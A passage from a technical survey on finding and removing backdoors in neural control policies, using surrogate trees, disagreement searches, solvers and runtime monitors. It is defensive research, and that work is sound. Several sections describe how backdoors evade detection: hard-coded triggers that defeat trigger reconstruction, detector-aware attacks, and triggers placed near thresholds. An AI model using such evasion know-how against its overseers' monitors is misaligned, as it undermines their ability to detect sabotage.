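*TMT* (2026) contains the closest removal experiment on control policies, though the paper is mainly about detecting when a robot's backdoor becomes active. It uses simulated robot arms that follow written instructions using camera images. Backdoors in their policies made the arms fail at their task, pursue a different goal or open the gripper too early. To remove the backdoors, *TMT* uses self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the backdoored policy teaches another copy.

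The method runs two versions of the same scene, one normal and one with the trigger present. The teacher sees only the normal version, and its actions move the arm in both. This produces pairs of views, o without the trigger and õ with it, and the student learns to take the normal action in response to either one:

loss = ‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖²

With the trigger present, the robot's task success rate rose from 0–0.4% to 92.2–95.5%, depending on the attack. Without the trigger, it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. *TMT* calls this evaluation preliminary.

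The loss shows why the method requires a known trigger. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so the first term is initially zero. If the training data contained only normal views, training would not change the student and the backdoor would remain. Pang and colleagues avoid this by scrambling some of the weights first, and a tree does not have this problem because it is built from scratch. Self-distillation can therefore repair a backdoor only after somebody has found it, and the result is another network that nobody can read.

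### Running the surrogate in place of the network

So far, a surrogate that omits the trigger has counted as a failure, but the omission becomes a benefit if the operator disconnects the network and lets the surrogate run the plant. The one-question pump tree, for instance, never floods the room. Fidelity also matters much less, because anyone who reads the surrogate is now reading the controller.

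Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, did this in simulation for gear changes in a car with an automatic transmission. They were motivated by regulation, because ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related software in cars, does not cover machine learning. Manufacturers therefore still rely on lookup tables that engineers tune by hand, which are simple to check and need very little computing power.

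They first trained networks to choose a gear from the car's speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. They then recorded each network's choice on a grid with 100 values per reading, a million states in all, and fitted trees of limited depth. To turn a tree into a table, they collected all of its thresholds. If the tree uses N₁, N₂ and N₃ thresholds on the three readings, the table has

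(N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × (N₃ + 1)

entries. The tree they examined most closely asks at most three questions before it chooses a gear. It has two thresholds for the car's speed, four for the engine speed and one for the pedal, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

| Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree with three levels | 40.88 | 0 |
| Conventional controller | 38.76 | 8 |

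A speed fault means the car strayed too far from the speed prescribed by a standard test drive. The tree's fuel economy was 12% lower than the network's, and it kept only about a quarter of the network's advantage over the conventional controller, but it followed the prescribed speed better than either. This was a favorable case, since Laflamme and colleagues picked the smallest tree that beat the conventional controller. Trees needed about nine levels to match their networks consistently. On test drives not used in training, three-level trees generally used more fuel and gave less consistent results, while six-level trees behaved much like the networks.

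Nobody had planted a backdoor in these networks, but the tree's size would limit which backdoors it could copy. Isolating a trigger region like the pump's takes at least five successive splits, so a three-level tree cannot do it even if the training grid contains triggered states. A nine-level tree could, so an operator who allows a deeper tree to recover lost performance also makes it easier for the tree to copy a backdoor. The table would also grow and become harder to check.

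A replacement can also introduce faults that the network never had. One of the 30 entries selects fifth gear when the car is moving faster than about 40 km/h, the engine is turning above 3,667 revolutions per minute and the pedal is no more than halfway down. The network and the conventional controller both stay in eighth gear in those conditions. The faulty rule is an artifact of keeping the tree small. Laflamme and colleagues point out that an engineer would notice it in the table, could change the entry to eighth gear by hand and then test whether the change helps. They ran their own tests only in simulation and left driving in real vehicles for later.

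### Buildings and power grids

In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) propose using a decision tree to control heating and cooling in buildings directly. The original controller is a planner instead of a trained policy. It tries out many random sequences of thermostat settings in a learned model of the building and applies the first setting of the best sequence. This randomness can make it erratic. In identical conditions, it had a more than 10% chance each of choosing the lowest heating setting (15°C) and the highest (22°C). To get stable examples, they run the planner repeatedly in each state and train the tree on its most frequent choice.

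Each such example takes about half a second to compute, and a coarse grid over the inputs would take 444 hours. They therefore take states from the building's records and add random noise with a spread of 1% to 9% of each reading's normal variation. They report that the tree saves 68.4% more energy than the best earlier method, improves comfort by 14.8% and needs less than a thousandth of the computation.

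Sampling close to trusted records also suits an operator who worries about backdoors, because the examples are unlikely to contain a rare trigger. An operator who wants to find a trigger should instead sample widely. No single set of states serves both purposes well, so it would make sense to fit two surrogates, one to run the plant and another to investigate the network.

The result also depends on where the states come from. If an operator distills the network in a tampered simulator like that of Rathbun and colleagues, the simulator's marked states may enter the training data along with the sabotaged actions, much like the 150 triggered prompts. This could help an investigation, but it could also copy the backdoor into the replacement.

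A readable replacement can be checked before anyone relies on it. An and colleagues require the thermostat setting to be below the room's temperature when the room is too warm and above it when the room is too cold. Software tests every leaf against these requirements and corrects any that fail. The check covers all possible inputs, so it would catch a leaf that heats an overheated room, whether the cause was a fitting error or sabotage. No such simple requirement exists when the room is already comfortable, so the method uses simulated runs to estimate how likely the room is to stay comfortable. A rare trigger could escape that test.

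The power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds lasted longer in simulation than the network it was distilled from, but its good average results hid a brief overload. In one episode that it completed, the tree loaded a power line to more than 1.2 times its limit. The researchers fitted the tree only to states in which some line was above 85% of its limit, and they warn that its rules may not carry over to the same switch positions under different electrical conditions. They recommend adding filters that block dangerous actions, checks of what would happen if a component failed, and a return to cautious operation in unfamiliar states. These safeguards would also limit the damage from any sabotage the tree had inherited from the network.

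### Losing the evidence

Replacing the network protects the plant but doesn't reveal whether anybody tampered with the network. That matters because the same network may be running at other sites, and its supplier may have provided other software. If the backdoor came from a tampered simulator, the next network trained in it could be compromised too.

Better performance after the switch does not prove that the network was sabotaged, since the grid tree also outperformed its network, which had not been sabotaged. Dmitruka and Freivalds offer ordinary explanations. Their network had not finished learning and chose at random among actions it rated about equally, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. Fitting the tree to stressed states also concentrated its limited leaves on the decisions that mattered most.

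An operator who replaces the network with the surrogate should keep an unaltered copy of the network's weights, along with the simulator and the operating logs, so that somebody can still attempt an exact conversion or compare the two policies' actions.

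## Searching for states where surrogate and network disagree

A surrogate that omits the backdoor describes the network poorly, but auditors can compare the network against it. A sabotaged action then appears as a mismatch, and checking a state takes one query to each model. Auditors still have to find a state in the trigger region and distinguish that mismatch from the harmless ones that any imperfect copy produces.

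### A clean student as the reference

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, start with a classifier trained on data to which an attacker has added specially marked images. The user distills this classifier on clean, unlabeled images, as Pang and colleagues later did. The student performed as well as a model that never had a backdoor. *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), by the same two researchers, adds a step in which the user runs both models on the training images and looks for images they classify differently. The original gives a marked image the attacker's label and the student does not, so the mismatch identifies the tampered data.

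That search is easy because the training set is a finite list known to contain triggers. The auditor of a controller usually has no such list. An exception is an operator who kept the rollouts from training the network in-house, in a simulator that later came under suspicion. If the simulator introduced a backdoor, the marked states are in those rollouts, because the network learned the backdoor from them. The operator could fit a surrogate to trusted plant data and run the surrogate and the network on every stored state.

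This search works only if the surrogate is free of the backdoor. Hong and colleagues found that a student trained on artificial inputs can learn the backdoor, and then the two models no longer disagree on triggered inputs. It is therefore better to fit the surrogate on states from normal operation, even though the search for disagreements has to cover a much wider range of states.

*BeDKD* (2025) looks for agreement between two models rather than disagreement. It trains a companion model, with the same structure as the suspicious one, on a few clean examples with deliberately wrong labels. This destroys the companion's ordinary behavior while a distillation step reinforces the backdoor, so agreement between the two models indicates a poisoned input. Using a tree as the companion would add nothing. A tree fitted to the pump's clean data with the actions swapped would stop the pump above 0.6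 and run it below, so it would agree with the network only in the trigger region, where the ordinary surrogate already disagrees.

### Fitting a tree to the disagreements

A list of mismatched states is hard to read when it is long. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, turn such lists into rules with a method called DeltaXplainer. They designed it to show what changes when a company retrains a model on newer data, but it needs only the ability to query two models, f and g. It treats their disagreement as a quantity to predict:

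Δ(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

The method has four steps:

1. Pool the data used to train the two models.
2. Run both models on every example and label it 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree.
3. Fit a decision tree to these labels, with a minimum number of examples per leaf as the only setting.
4. Keep the leaves that predict disagreement and write the path to each one as a rule, merging all tests of the same reading into one interval.

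On a synthetic dataset of loan applications, one of the resulting rules selected applicants with a salary above 170,824.88, an education level of at most 6.17 and an age above 109.62. It covered 182 of the 10,000 examples. The age is impossible because the researchers had shifted the ages, salaries and education levels in the newer data for the test. The rule correctly identifies where the two models had learned different things.

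To test the method more widely, they trained one model on the first part of a dataset, altered the later part, and then trained a second model on the whole dataset. They added slight noise to some readings, shuffled values, or shifted some readings by a fixed amount. The table gives averages over ten runs, with tree leaves as small as a single example. *Precision* is the share of predicted disagreements that are real, and *recall* is the share of real disagreements that the tree finds.

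| Data | Change | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Fixed shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Electricity prices | Fixed shift | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 45 |
| Electricity prices | Shuffled values | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 550 |
| Electricity prices | Slight noise | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 62 |
| Loans | Slight noise | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 15 |

The last row most resembles a backdoor, because the two models differed on very few examples. The tree was 99% accurate but missed 88% of the disagreements. A tree that always predicted agreement would have been about as accurate. When Rida and colleagues required each leaf to hold at least 1% of the examples, the method returned no rules for this case.

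The pump's trigger would disappear in the same way, because only about four of 100,000 uniformly drawn states lie in the trigger region, and a 1% minimum requires 1,000 states per leaf. Pooling the training data is also the wrong first step for an audit. Rida and colleagues assume that the interesting differences lie where there is data, but an attacker puts the trigger elsewhere. An auditor should instead draw states from the whole range of readings.

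With those two changes, a tree fitted to disagreements has an advantage over one fitted to actions. In the original data, nobody can tell which four states deserve more weight. Once the surrogate has accounted for the ordinary behavior, those four are the only ones labeled 1, so the auditor can weight them more heavily. If each counts about 25,000 times as much as an agreement, disagreements and agreements have equal total weight and the impurity of the whole set is 0.5. The effective α of a branch that isolates the trigger with five questions then rises from 0.000016 to 0.1, and ordinary pruning no longer removes it.

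### Telling sabotage from a misplaced threshold

If the pump surrogate's threshold is at 0.61 instead of 0.60, the region where it disagrees harmlessly with the network is 250 times the size of the trigger region. A uniform sample of 100,000 states then produces about 1,004 mismatches, of which four are sabotage. Checking each mismatch for a minute would take almost 17 hours.

Ranking the mismatches by their distance from the surrogate's decision boundary separates the two kinds at once. A fitting error usually moves a boundary slightly, so the states it affects lie close to that boundary. A trigger can be anywhere. For a tree that tests one reading at a time, each leaf is a box that confines reading j to an interval from aⱼ to bⱼ, and the distance from a state s to the box is

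distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + …), where dⱼ = max(aⱼ − sⱼ, 0, sⱼ − bⱼ)

The auditor measures the distance from each state to the nearest leaf that gives the network's action. For the pump, every state in the slab is within 0.01 of such a leaf, while the four triggered states are at least 0.29 away, so they go to the top of the list.

The ranking requires readings on a common scale, since otherwise differences in pressure units could outweigh all other differences. It also becomes less useful as trees grow, because in a tree with 1,800 questions, like those for the drones, most states may lie close to some boundary. An attacker who knows the method could place the trigger right next to an ordinary threshold, though on the pump this would do little damage, because near 0.60 it hardly matters whether the pump runs.

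Ranking by outcome deals with that case directly. The auditor starts two simulations from the mismatched state, lets the network run one and the surrogate run the other, and compares the total costs J:

gap(s) = J(network from s) − J(surrogate from s)

Both simulations should use the same random disturbances, so that any difference comes from the controllers. Suppose the tank's level rises by 0.01 per step while the pump is off. From a level of 0.605, one controller starts pumping slightly earlier than the other, and with the reward function used earlier, their total rewards differ by about 0.1. From a level of 0.95 in the trigger region, the surrogate lowers the water, but the network leaves the pump off. If inflow and pressure stay inside their windows for five steps, the network's tank overflows and the difference is about 50.

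The gap is visible only if the network keeps control of its own simulation. If the auditor applied the network's action once and then let the surrogate take over, the level would peak at 0.96 and the gap would be close to zero.

The sign of the gap also matters. A rough copy normally does worse than the original, so a state from which the surrogate does much better deserves attention. Such a gap doesn't prove sabotage, since the power-grid tree outperformed a network that nobody had sabotaged. Sumit and colleagues recommend that audits of distilled language models also include a student trained without the teacher. For a plant, this could be a second controller trained from scratch in a trusted simulator. If it agrees with the surrogate rather than the network, a fitting error in the surrogate becomes a less likely explanation.

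Ranking disagreements by their simulated outcomes requires a simulator that has not been tampered with. In a simulator used to plant the backdoor, like that of Rathbun and colleagues, the sabotage would rank as an improvement. The ranking also misses damage that the simulator does not model, such as wear on a pump that switches on and off too often.

The auditor can remove harmless mismatches by correcting the surrogate. A decision tree fitted to the disagreements would describe the slab with one short rule, "h between 0.60 and 0.61", which an engineer would recognize as a misplaced threshold. Once the auditor corrects that threshold and repeats the comparison, the only mismatches left are in the trigger region.

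### Searching instead of sampling

Ranking helps only if the sample contains a triggered state, and uniform sampling needs about 75,000 queries to make that likely. An active search tries to need fewer by using each answer to choose the next query. It requires a score that shows whether it is getting closer. Where the surrogate runs the pump, the natural score is the network's margin in favor of stopping:

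m(s) = output for "stop" − output for "run"

A mismatch is a state with m(s) above zero. With access to the weights, the auditor can compute the gradient of m, which gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and move the state a small step that way:

s ← s + η × gradient of m at s

where η sets the step size. An auditor who can only query the network but sees its action probabilities can use an evolutionary search instead. It scores a group of states, keeps the best, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats.

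Both methods depend on how the network behaves just outside the trigger region. Suppose its preference for running the pump starts to weaken when each reading is within 0.05 of its window. The score then guides the search only within a zone that fills 0.15 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.00216 of the space, 54 times the volume of the trigger region. About 1,400 random starting points give a 95% chance that at least one lands in the zone, and from there the gradient leads to the trigger. If the preference does not weaken at all outside the trigger region, or if the auditor sees only the chosen actions, the score is flat and the search is no better than random sampling.

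Networks that learn a backdoor from examples often react to more than the exact trigger. Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen language models to refuse requests that ended in a particular two-letter string, and the models also refused 99% of requests that ended in one of six other two-letter strings. For Gemma models, the figure was only 13%. A learned trigger region can therefore be much larger than the attacker intended, but an auditor cannot assume that it will be.

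An attacker can also remove the guidance on purpose. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) compared ordinary backdoors, which a game-playing policy learns in training, with hard-coded ones, in which an if-statement hands control to a separate losing policy when the trigger appears. They tested two existing defenses that reconstruct the trigger by optimization, and scored each by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged step looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing). The defenses averaged 0.714 and 0.718 against learned backdoors, but 0.500 and 0.503 against hard-coded ones, where the first defense ran in a version that needs only queries. A supplier who hands over only a network's weights cannot include an if-statement, but could set a few ReLU neurons by hand to much the same effect.

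Even when a search finds something, the result may be too inaccurate to use. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied several defenses to a backdoored policy for the game Breakout, which scored 445 normally and 33 when an attacker used the trigger. After a repair based on Neural Cleanse, a method for reconstructing triggers in image classifiers, the policy scored 23 under attack. SHINE, a method designed for reinforcement learning, raised the score to 571, but reconstructing the triggers took 4.8 hours in tests on Atari games. Yu and colleagues also found that SHINE has difficulty with triggers made up of a sequence of events.

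These defenses reconstruct triggers without a surrogate. A surrogate would give such a search a better-defined target because it provides the normal action for every state, but it would not add a gradient where the search score is flat.

### Solvers that can prove agreement

A solver can check for disagreement across a whole region at once, even where the score is flat. Each leaf of the surrogate is a box with one action, so the auditor can use the solver to maximize m(s) over the box. If the maximum is zero or less, the network never prefers another action there, which proves that it agrees with the surrogate throughout the leaf. If the maximum is above zero, the solver returns a state where they disagree.

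The difficulty is that ReLU neurons switch on and off. Let z be the sum that a neuron computes and y = max(0, z) its output, and suppose that within the box z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. The solver describes the neuron with linear inequalities and a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ Uδ
y ≤ z − L(1 − δ)

These force y to equal z when δ = 1 and to equal zero when δ = 0. The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The maximum of this program is at least as high as the true maximum, so if it is zero or less, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, solves both cases, and continues with any that remain unresolved. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

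Small boxes make this much easier. If z ranges from −1 to 3, the relaxed problem allows an output of up to 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is zero. If z ranges only from −0.1 to 0.3, the error at z = 0 is at most 0.075. In a small enough box, many neurons never change sign and need no switch. A surrogate with many leaves therefore gives the solver tighter bounds and fewer switches to start with.

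The misplaced threshold also causes harmless mismatches in this search. If the solver searched the whole leaf where the surrogate stops the pump, it would immediately return a state at a level of, say, 0.605. The auditor should exclude a margin on both sides of the boundary. If the solver searches only levels above 0.66, for instance, there are no harmless mismatches to find. It will return either a state in the trigger region or a proof, which random sampling cannot provide, that the network runs the pump at every level above 0.66, whatever the inflow and pressure.

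A solver is limited mainly by the number of switches. In the worst case, each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Reluplex, the solver used in the 2018 Pong tests, could take more than an hour to check small shifts around a single state. Solvers have improved since, but an auditor has to cover whole leaves, which are far larger than the neighborhood of one state. An auditor who already has a complete list of a network's linear pieces can avoid the switches by solving one linear program for each overlap between a piece and a leaf. The Rejoin controller has 6.4 million pieces, so with one overlap per piece and one millisecond per program, this would take a little under two hours on one processor core.

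Outcomes are harder to check than single actions, because a solver would need a copy of the network for every step to prove that no mismatch leads to a flood. That approach failed beyond 10 steps on CartPole. It makes more sense to use the solver to find mismatches and a simulator to measure how much damage they do.

Smooth neurons such as tanh rule out an exact conversion, but they are less of an obstacle to a solver. The solver needs only upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output, and it can tighten those bounds by dividing the box further.

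### Comparing the two while the plant runs

An operator can also run the surrogate alongside the network and compare their actions at every step. Nobody then has to find the trigger in advance, because the comparison happens in the state that the attacker has brought about. However, the warning comes only when the sabotage has begun.

The alarm rate in normal operation is one minus the surrogate's operating fidelity, so high average fidelity is useful here. The heating controller makes 480 decisions a day, so a surrogate with 97.9% fidelity would raise about ten false alarms a day, and one with 78.3% fidelity would raise about 104.

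Using the surrogate's action at every mismatch would be safe, but the plant would then always carry out the surrogate's action, making the network redundant. To benefit from the network, the operator has to use the network's action in harmless disagreements and intervene only in those that are far from a boundary or that a quick simulation shows to be dangerous.

The defense that Guo and Huang propose, PolicyGuard, does without a surrogate. It records up to 200 steps from each of 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a measure of its own uncertainty with every prediction. The uncertainty is low near the recorded examples and rises with distance from them. With a single example at distance d, and a constant γ that sets the scale, it is essentially

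uncertainty = 1 − e^(−d²/γ²)

which is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of γ and 0.98 at twice that. PolicyGuard applies this to combinations of state and action, after a neural network has summarized the steps leading up to them. Because the summary requires a complete episode, it joins the steps seen so far to the endings of many recorded episodes and averages the middle half of the resulting uncertainties. A step with high uncertainty is suspect.

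Guo and Huang tested it on three Atari games, where the trigger was a small patch of pixels, and on four two-player games with simulated bodies, where it was a series of moves by the opponent. The table gives average AUROC scores:

| Defense | Patch, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent, learned | Opponent, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
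| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | not applicable | not applicable |

STRIP, which comes from image classification, needs the policy's action probabilities, and SHINE needs the whole episode before it can evaluate any step. PolicyGuard needs neither, and hard-coding the backdoor did not help the attacker. The hard-coding result is encouraging for surrogates, since comparing their actions with the network's also does not depend on how the backdoor works internally.

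PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of the steps sabotaged by a newer attack, Q-Inception, in Pong and 79.6% in Breakout. It also raised false alarms on 10.1% and 9.7% of normal steps, respectively. Half of the steps in the main test set came from backdoored policies, whereas a real trigger may be very rare. If it occurred once in a million steps, these rates would produce more than 100,000 false alarms for every true one. The heating plant makes 480 decisions a day, so it would have about 48 false alarms daily. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more sabotage.

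There is usually some time to react before a backdoored policy loses. The policies needed at least seven consecutive bad steps to lose an Atari game and ten to lose a two-player game, and Guo and Huang tested detection on the first four bad steps. They also tried an attacker who knew about the detector and chose sabotaged actions that looked normal to it. The policy learned this backdoor only once more than 40% of its training was poisoned, and by then it played noticeably worse and its uncertainty scores had risen well above normal.

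Guo and Huang's theoretical argument is weaker than these tests. They prove that sabotaged steps have higher uncertainty on average, but they assume that such steps lie farther from the recorded examples, which is most of what they need to show. The pump's trigger combines readings that are each normal, so steps containing it may lie close to those examples. They acknowledge that the method needs a clean environment, detects sabotage but doesn't correct it, and has not been tested with the noisy sensors of a physical plant. In simulation, detection got noticeably worse once they added enough random noise to the states.

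BehaviorGuard, the defense by Yu and colleagues, also intervenes. It compares the probability pₖ that the policy gives each action with that action's mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ in clean runs:

drift = ½ × the sum over all actions k of [(pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]²

A step counts as abnormal if its drift exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about one normal step in 20 is also flagged. After five abnormal steps in a row, the defense has a one-half probability of replacing the policy's action with the most common action at that point in clean runs. On Breakout with the trigger present, this raised the score from 33 to 518. The area under the detection curve was above 0.90 on all the Atari games. Yu and colleagues report that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present, which would let an operator notice a backdoor before anyone used it. This may not hold beyond the attacks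 they tested, because an attacker could build a network that matches a clean one everywhere outside the trigger region.

The drift score would not work on the pump, because its baseline does not depend on the state. Suppose the pump runs half the time and the network always gives its chosen action a probability near 1. Each action's probability then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the drift is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 at every step, whether the network stops the pump when the tank is empty or when it is about to overflow. The replacement action depends only on how many steps have passed, so it would be no better than a guess. A surrogate gives the expected action for the current level, inflow and pressure, so it would show the mismatch at the first sabotaged step. Waiting for five mismatches in a row, starting from a level of 0.95, would leave almost no time before the tank overflowed.

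## Reading the surrogate's rules for odd behavior

Searching for disagreements between the surrogate and the neural policy works only if the surrogate does not reproduce the backdoor. If it does, the tree contains a rule that describes the sabotage, and someone who knows the plant can look for that rule by reading the tree, before any trigger has occurred.

### Four signs of a planted rule

The full pump tree divides the space of readings like this:

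| Conditions | Share of the space | Action |
|---|---|---|
| h ≤ 0.6 | 60% | stop |
| h from 0.6 to 0.9 | 30% | run |
| h > 0.9, p < 0.70 | 7% | run |
| h > 0.9, p > 0.72 | 2.8% | run |
| h > 0.9, p from 0.70 to 0.72, q > 0.42 | 0.116% | run |
| h > 0.9, p from 0.70 to 0.72, q < 0.40 | 0.08% | run |
| h > 0.9, p from 0.70 to 0.72, q from 0.40 to 0.42 | 0.004% | stop |

An inspector can check each leaf for four suspicious signs: a tiny region, a condition on a sensor that is physically irrelevant to the action, an action opposite to that of every adjacent leaf, and narrow windows on several sensors at once. Legitimate rules can show some of these signs too. For example, the pump might also have an emergency stop that switches it off when h is above 0.6 and p is above 0.98, because pressure that high means the outlet pipe is blocked.

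The trigger leaf is the smallest in the table. Two harmless leaves also cover well under 1% of the space, but they exist only because the tree cut around the trigger. The emergency stop covers 0.8%, which is 200 times the trigger's share. This difference can disappear if the inspector counts how often the plant enters each leaf instead of measuring the leaf's volume. In a year without a blockage, the emergency stop has a count of zero, and the trigger may too.

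The test for irrelevant sensors is easy to apply to a pump rule that depends on the date, for example. The hidden rule passes at first glance because it uses inflow and pressure, which are both good reasons to run or stop a pump. But its action changes oddly as inflow rises. With the tank nearly full and the pressure at 0.71, the pump runs at an inflow of 0.39, stops at 0.41 and runs again at 0.43. The emergency stop, by contrast, has a single pressure threshold, and the pump stays off at every pressure above it. An inspector should therefore write down in advance how they expect a rise in each reading to affect the action, and question any rule that switches the action and then switches it back as the reading rises.

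The trigger leaf touches all five of the leaves that run the pump and none that stop it. The emergency stop takes a different action from the leaf next to it at a pressure of 0.98, but at a level of 0.6 it borders the large region where the pump is also off. It therefore passes the strict version of the test, though it would fail a looser version that flagged any leaf differing from most of its neighbors. An attacker could also pass the strict version by extending the trigger down to a level of 0.6, which would make the trigger region only four times larger. An exact conversion may split the trigger region across several leaves, so the inspector has to merge neighboring leaves with the same action before applying this test.

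The hidden rule requires two readings to fall within windows 0.02 wide at the same moment, while the emergency stop has no such window. A single narrow window can be legitimate, since some machines have to avoid a band of speeds at which they vibrate. It is much harder to think of a physical reason for requiring two separate readings to fall within narrow limits at once.

The hidden rule thus fails every test, although it fails the irrelevant-sensor test only when the inspector looks at how the action changes. The emergency stop fails up to two, depending on how strictly the inspector applies them. A failed test is a reason to ask an engineer about the rule, and a good answer should be enough to clear an emergency stop.

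This works only if the tree's inputs mean something to the reader. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distills video game policies into trees and linear models whose inputs are 16 numbers that another neural network computes from the screen. Unlike a pump's sensor readings, these numbers have no names, so an inspector cannot easily say which of them should matter.

### What readers have found so far

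Readable models have exposed unintended behavior in several published cases, none involving a planted backdoor. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case, from the game Pong, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a small ReLU network to play using named objects and relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles, and then distilled the network into a decision tree with VIPER.

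For one state of the game, the path through the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%. The agent's score did not reveal the shortcut, since it averaged 17.2 points, compared with 14.6 for a human player. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent did no better than random play.

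Conventional networks that play from the screen image failed in the same way. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, so these networks seemed to be relying on the right objects. The tree was more informative because it showed how the agent used each object. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the inputs and trained a new agent, which could play both versions of the game.

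The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues distilled with INTERPRETER had the same weakness, because one of its six tests used the opponent's height. They replaced that height by hand with the ball's. The edited program played the normal game equally well and did no worse when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for bringing them to the surface, and neither the network nor the distilled program learned to do it. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up once it has collected a diver. This raised the share of cases with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

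Kohler and colleagues cite Delfosse and colleagues for both flaws, so the edits are stronger evidence that people can correct a readable policy than that they would discover a flaw by reading it. The edits also leave the original network unchanged, so if it still runs the submarine, it will still leave the divers underwater.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) train a tree directly instead of distilling one from a network. Their method, SYMPOL, adjusts the tree to earn more reward, much as other methods adjust a network. They used it on a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task, but its rules were essentially to follow the wall and avoid lava, with nothing about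 finding the goal. In new grids with the goal and lava at random positions, the agent got stuck. When they trained a new tree on randomized grids, the agent did look for the goal.

They argue that a distilled tree could not be read this way with the same confidence, because it may differ from the policy it describes. Across their control tasks, distilling a network into a five-level tree reduced reward by 3.4 standard deviations, where 0.8 already counts as large. On the grid world itself, however, the distilled trees earned about as much reward as the network. SYMPOL avoids the mismatch, but like other methods that don't use a teacher network, it cannot help audit a network that somebody else supplied.

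In *AI/ML for Network Security*, a 2022 paper from outside the control literature, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues used a method called TRUSTEE to distill published classifiers of internet traffic into decision trees. One classifier was a neural network that distinguished encrypted VPN connections from ordinary ones with nearly perfect accuracy, using the first 784 bytes of each recording. The distilled tree used only three of those bytes and still matched the network on every test example. The three bytes came from headers unrelated to encryption. The ordinary recordings all included an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte positions held different kinds of information in the two groups.

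Another classifier, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), was supposed to recognize 13 kinds of attack. The distilled tree identified one of them, Heartbleed, by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that input, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the recordings had never closed the connection. They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close it, and the classifier missed all of them.

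These behaviors were far more common than a trigger would be:

| Behavior | Readable model | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Following the opponent's paddle in Pong | Distilled tree | Throughout ordinary play |
| Leaving divers underwater in Seaquest | Distilled program | 81.4% of cases |
| Following the wall in the grid world | Tree trained directly | Every run of the original task |
| Reading headers to detect VPNs | Distilled tree | Every connection |
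| Detecting Heartbleed by packet size | Distilled tree | About 7% of the balanced training data |
| Stopping the pump on the trigger | None published | One step in a million |

The first four behaviors appeared many times in any reasonable sample of ordinary data, and their rules governed so many decisions that even a small tree had to include them. Heartbleed comes closest to a rare event. A quarter of the original data contained as few as three Heartbleed examples, compared with as many as 680,000 of another attack. Jacobs and colleagues repeated the rare examples until every class was equally common, which is why the Heartbleed rule appeared at the top of the tree. They could do this because each example was labeled, whereas triggered states are not.

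Like Ringer and Tokic's pruning, TRUSTEE drops the branches that handle the fewest examples, on the grounds that they mostly reflect overfitting. For the Heartbleed classifier, this reduced an unreadable tree of 899 nodes to three main branches. But someone looking for a backdoor should start with those least-used branches. Jacobs and colleagues note that a single confirmed shortcut proves that a classifier is untrustworthy, but finding none does not prove that it can be trusted.

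### Rules that the network does not follow

A drawback of starting with the smallest branches is that they are also the most likely to be artifacts of the fitting. For example, Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on a simplified Pong in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and the opponent is a wall. VIPER distilled a network into a 31-node tree, and both the network and the tree played perfectly in 50 test games of 250 steps each.

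They then used Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to check every start with the ball in the upper half of the screen. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, losing the game. They examined this case and found a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action. They fixed this by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

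The network did not lose from that starting position. An inspector with only the tree would have seen a harmful action in a small region and could easily have accused the supplier of sabotage. The result does not clear the network either, because Bastani and colleagues say they cannot rule out other positions from which it loses.

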